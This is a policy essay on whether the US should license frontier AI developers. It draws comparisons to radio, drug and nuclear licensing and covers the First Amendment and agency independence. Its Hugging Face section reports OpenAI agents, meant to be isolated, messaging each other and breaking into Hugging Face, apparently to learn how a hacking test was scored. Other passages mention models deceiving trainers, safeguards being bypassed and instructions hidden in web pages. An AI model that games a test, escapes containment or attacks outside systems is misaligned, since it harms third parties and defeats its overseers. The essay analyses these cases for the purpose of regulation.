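Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. None of these AI bills had become law by the start of December, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

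The FRONTIER Act had been furthest along. It was introduced on July 23 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. The original would have overridden many state laws on how companies build AI models, but her version would override only those less strict than the federal rules. It would also require more incident reports, and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

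Democrats cannot pass most bills on their own because they are four votes short of the 60 needed in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House if every member voted. Audits, incident reports and emergency powers have supporters in both parties, so they have a better chance than a ban or a general licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Until Congress passes a law of this kind, Commerce can send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

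## Does frontier AI risk justify licensing as interference did?

Congress licensed broadcasters because two stations on one frequency could make each other unintelligible. Frontier AI developers don't obstruct each other this way. OpenAI can train a model while Anthropic trains another, and customers can use both. The companies compete for chips and electricity, but they can buy these on the market without an official having to allocate them. The case for licensing developers therefore rests on the harm their models might do to other people.

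### Interference and AI harm compared

Interference mostly hurt listeners, who lost an evening's music, and stations, which lost listeners. An AI model could harm people who have never used it or heard of its developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) mention large cyberattacks, biological weapons made with a model's help, and models that deceive the people training them. They stress that experts disagree about how large these risks are and when they will arise. But if even one of them is realistic, the possible harm is far greater than the loss of a broadcast.

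Listeners heard radio interference as soon as it began, but a dangerous ability in a model is not immediately apparent. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous properties to appear during training, when developers will find them hardest to measure. A company may also learn from outsiders what its own tests missed, as Anthropic did when Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards.

Radio regulators could usually undo a mistake by moving a station. In 1927 the FRC let nearly every existing station continue and tried to sort out the interference afterwards. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and no later order can reverse a deadly attack. This irreversibility is a better reason for requiring permission in advance than any that radio offered.

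The commission had only 96 channels, so it had to turn away people who were able to run a station. Nothing comparable limits the number of AI developers, so an agency could license every company that met its safety conditions.

An unlicensed radio station reveals its location when it transmits. A government could probably also find a data center training a frontier model, because training requires a large facility full of specialized chips, although *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) calls for better ways to track and detect heavy computing. Finding someone who is running a copy of a finished model is much harder. A smaller model may need only a few machines in a private building, which give off nothing that someone outside could measure.

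### What operators gain from a rule

Suppose two equally strong stations in one city share a frequency. Each can broadcast in the early or the late evening, and the early audience is larger. In each cell below, the first number is station A's earnings and the second is station B's.

| | B broadcasts early | B broadcasts late |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcasts early | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A broadcasts late | 40, 60 | 0, 0 |

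If both stations choose the same hours, they drown each other out and earn nothing. Each would like the early hours, so they may quarrel, as stations sometimes did on 360 meters in 1922. Once a rule gives the early hours to A, B has no reason to break it, because moving would cut its earnings from 40 to zero. Both stations therefore want some rule and will mostly keep it without much policing. This depends on their having similar power, since a much stronger station, such as Brinkley's in Mexico, could ignore its neighbors.

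Now suppose two AI developers have each finished a model and can either spend six months testing it or release it immediately. The third number in each cell is the expected loss to everyone else, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Each tested model adds 5 to that loss, and each untested model adds 60.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50, −10 | 20, 70, −65 |
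| A releases now | 70, 20, −65 | 55, 55, −120 |

Developer A earns 70 by releasing now instead of 50 if developer B tests, and 55 instead of 20 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both release. Neither has a reason to ask for a rule that requires testing, since each earns 55 without it and 50 with it. The rule would cost the two developers 10 together and save everyone else 110.

The numbers are invented, and a small change to them alters the result. If accidents also drove away customers, so that each developer earned only 40 when both released untested models, each would still release. But both would now be better off under a rule that bound them equally. Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing is consistent with this version, but also with an established company's wish to keep out newcomers.

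A license is one way to change these incentives, and liability is another. If each developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, A would do better by testing than by releasing, whatever B did. A would earn 45 instead of 10 if B tested, and 15 instead of losing 5 if B released. Liability works less well for rare disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the victims of a biological attack might never learn that a model had helped. For such harms, the government has a good reason to require precautions in advance.

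### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 one developer's operations did damage another company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

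The incident partly resembles radio interference. OpenAI did not plan to attack Hugging Face, just as the owner of a drifting transmitter did not plan to ruin his neighbor's program, and in both cases the victim had no say in the precautions. The incident also supports the claim that powerful models can harm outsiders, which had rested largely on forecasts and laboratory tests.

But the attack gives little support to a license that covers only the release of a model, because OpenAI was running an internal test. A law that required more tests of hacking ability could even have increased the danger, unless it also told developers how to contain those tests. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days and didn't need a licensing agency to discover it. The responsible company was identifiable and rich, and breaking into computers was already illegal. Liability could therefore work fairly well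 in such a case, though it would do little about agents that left no trace.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. No licensing law required this, so an accident can evidently make a developer slow down, at least briefly, while its rivals continue.

### Wheeler's objections and open-weight models

In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing large AI developers. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses, and in his experience they kept competitors out and made their holders rich. The holders then used their political influence to weaken the public duties that came with a license. He expected an AI license to be a similar "golden ticket".

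The early profits of NBC and CBS support his view of broadcasting. But the networks' advantage depended partly on the fixed number of channels, and an AI agency would not have to limit the number of licenses. If any developer that passed the safety tests could get a license, a license would be worth much less. The cost of passing could still keep small companies out. A $10 million compliance bill would be 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Established developers would also have a large influence on the tests, since they know the most about the models.

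Wheeler also argued that open models would escape licensing, and he compared their unlicensed use to pirate radio. One pirate station that the FCC closed while he was chairman consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison understates the difficulty of enforcement, because the FCC uses direction-finding vehicles to trace pirates' signals and a privately run model doesn't send any.

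In 2024 Wheeler described open models as less powerful but good enough for many uses. By September 2026 the best of them were much more capable, though they still trailed the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, on the index of general ability published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Xiaomi reported scores of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 45 and 44 for the next two open-weight models in its comparison. The gap was about 12 points, or a fifth of Claude's score. That gap doesn't measure how many months the open models need to catch up, or how much less dangerous they are.

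Licensing the most capable closed models can do some good while they remain ahead of open ones. Software companies could use those models to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as strong. Once an open model can do the same things, restricting the closed one achieves little. The three open-weight models in Xiaomi's comparison all come from Chinese companies. An American agency could not control them, just as the FRC could not control Brinkley's transmitter in Mexico. Mexico eventually accepted limits in return for clear channels of its own. China would need some other reason to restrain its developers, such as fear of attacks on its own computers.

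Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. Governments might then consider restricting who could possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might well fail without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident in spending heavily to protect essential infrastructure, partly with frontier models.

Wheeler proposed a new agency that would enforce standards on all AI products according to their effects. He gave the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on radio emissions although its owner needed no license. Such standards suit fraud and discrimination, which the law already defines and courts can often remedy. They offer less protection against a biological weapon, because the penalty would come only after the attack.

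### Drug approval and reactor licenses

Drug regulators also license products, but they do it because the products may be dangerous. Salvador recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a new liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and began to require proof that drugs worked.

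Salvador proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. A developer would need authorization before any training run above a certain size. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and which precautions had to continue. Salvador says two of the main difficulties are writing a complete list of conditions and designing reliable experiments. Massengill's mistake was easier to prevent, because a laboratory could identify the poison by testing for it.

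Carpenter (2024), who wrote a history of the FDA, doubts that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI. One problem is defining the product. A drug has a fixed formula, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new software after an agency has approved it. Carpenter also considers the harms deeply uncertain. A trial with thousands of patients can show roughly how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can yet list everything a frontier model might do wrong, let alone estimate how likely each failure is. Harm might also spread from one system to another, and because many people build, adapt and use a model, approving its original developer covers only part of the risk. Carpenter does think that better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

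Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A widely used AI system can become more dangerous when, for instance, users discover a way around its safeguards or an attacker hides instructions in a web page the system reads. They think banks are a closer comparison, since a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

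Nuclear regulation covers continuing risks. A reactor's owner needs separate permits to build and operate it, and must accept constant inspection and train its operators to strict standards. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few operators and in the possibility of an accident that costs more than the owner can pay. But a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied over the internet, and engineers understand how reactors fail far better than how models do. A reactor-style license would therefore suit a data center that trains frontier models better than a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

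### The standard and the First Amendment

An AI licensing agency should not have a test as open as the Radio Act's "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that if the First Amendment covers AI models, courts will treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint, a system in which speakers need official permission before they speak. Unless such a system regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, it must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. The Radio Act allowed appeals, but its standard was vague and a station had to prove that it deserved renewal. The Supreme Court accepted licensing in the 1943 network case because there weren't enough frequencies for everyone, a reason the government could not give for licensing AI developers.

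How far the First Amendment applies to AI is uncertain. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program, and the courts sided with him because he had used the code to communicate ideas. On that reasoning, Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with each other, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads as an argument. They expect it to protect what people write with a model's help. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions, and the Bernstein decision does not bind other courts.

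The legal standard would also depend on the type of safety test. If an agency tested whether a model could break into computers, regardless of the opinions it expressed, the government might need to show only that the test was substantially related to an important interest. If the agency required a model to withhold certain text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, a court might require the rule to be narrow and to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

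A licensing law would therefore be safer in court if it listed the dangers that could justify a refusal. The list would also help developers, who could learn the grounds for refusal before they spent their money. The law should also forbid the agency to consider a model's political opinions, although the Radio Act's ban on censorship did little to protect Robert Shuler.

The drawback is that detailed rules go out of date, and agencies are slow to change them. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and reviewing the final version can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Commerce, by contrast, imposed and lifted its controls on Fable in eighteen days. Congress could exempt the agency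 from some of these steps, or put the list of dangers in the statute and let the agency revise only the tests. Developers would then have less warning of a new test, but the agency could not invent a new reason for refusing them a license.

### Staff and independence

An AI agency would need experts from the start, which the FRC lacked, but it would have far fewer companies to understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a small staff could get to know each one well. The agency would probably have to recruit from those companies, though, and its employees might hope to return to them.

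A commission now offers less protection against control by one person than many senators wanted from the Federal Radio Commission in 1927. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices struck down a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the President must be able to remove its members at will. An agency that licensed AI developers would almost certainly exercise the same kind of power.

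The majority also thought that protecting officials from the President often makes them more obedient to Congress. The FRC's history supports this, since southern members of Congress obtained regional quotas by holding up the bill that kept the commission running. But presidential control is also risky. The judge who blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses found that the network was likely to prove the review was retaliation for its programs.

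On the day of the FTC decision, the Court upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. If three of five members belonged to the President's party, a rule requiring four votes would make at least one vote from the other party necessary.

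The President could defeat that rule by dismissing the two other members, which would leave the agency unable to act. Under a licensing system, no developer could then legally release a new model. If the law instead let developers proceed unless the agency stopped them, nobody could stop the release of a dangerous model. Congress should therefore settle in advance what happens to pending applications when an agency cannot decide them.

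### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of each model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and it doesn't state government policy.

They chose spending because the usual measure, the computing power used in training, has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Newer models also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, which adds nothing to the training total. It is also hard to decide what belongs in that total, such as whether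 a failed training run that restarts from an earlier point counts once or twice. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would let developers avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Regulating the company would also cover dangers that don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A model that can act skillfully on its own might be dangerous when combined with one that can provide information about biological weapons, even if each is harmless alone. This approach suits the Hugging Face attack better than a license to release a model would, because OpenAI's failure was in how it ran and contained a test.

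At a minimum, a developer would have to report regularly on new abilities and how it had tested for them. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for risky decisions. The strictest law would resemble the supervision of nuclear reactors and could include an operating license for the company. Only that license would be licensing in the Radio Act's sense. The company might not need new permission for every model, so an overworked agency would cause fewer delays. But the agency might not examine a particular model before its release unless Congress also gave it the power to block releases.

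A large developer might split its research among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They have a weaker answer for a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A spending threshold would miss that company, and a law could cover it only by returning to some test of the model itself.
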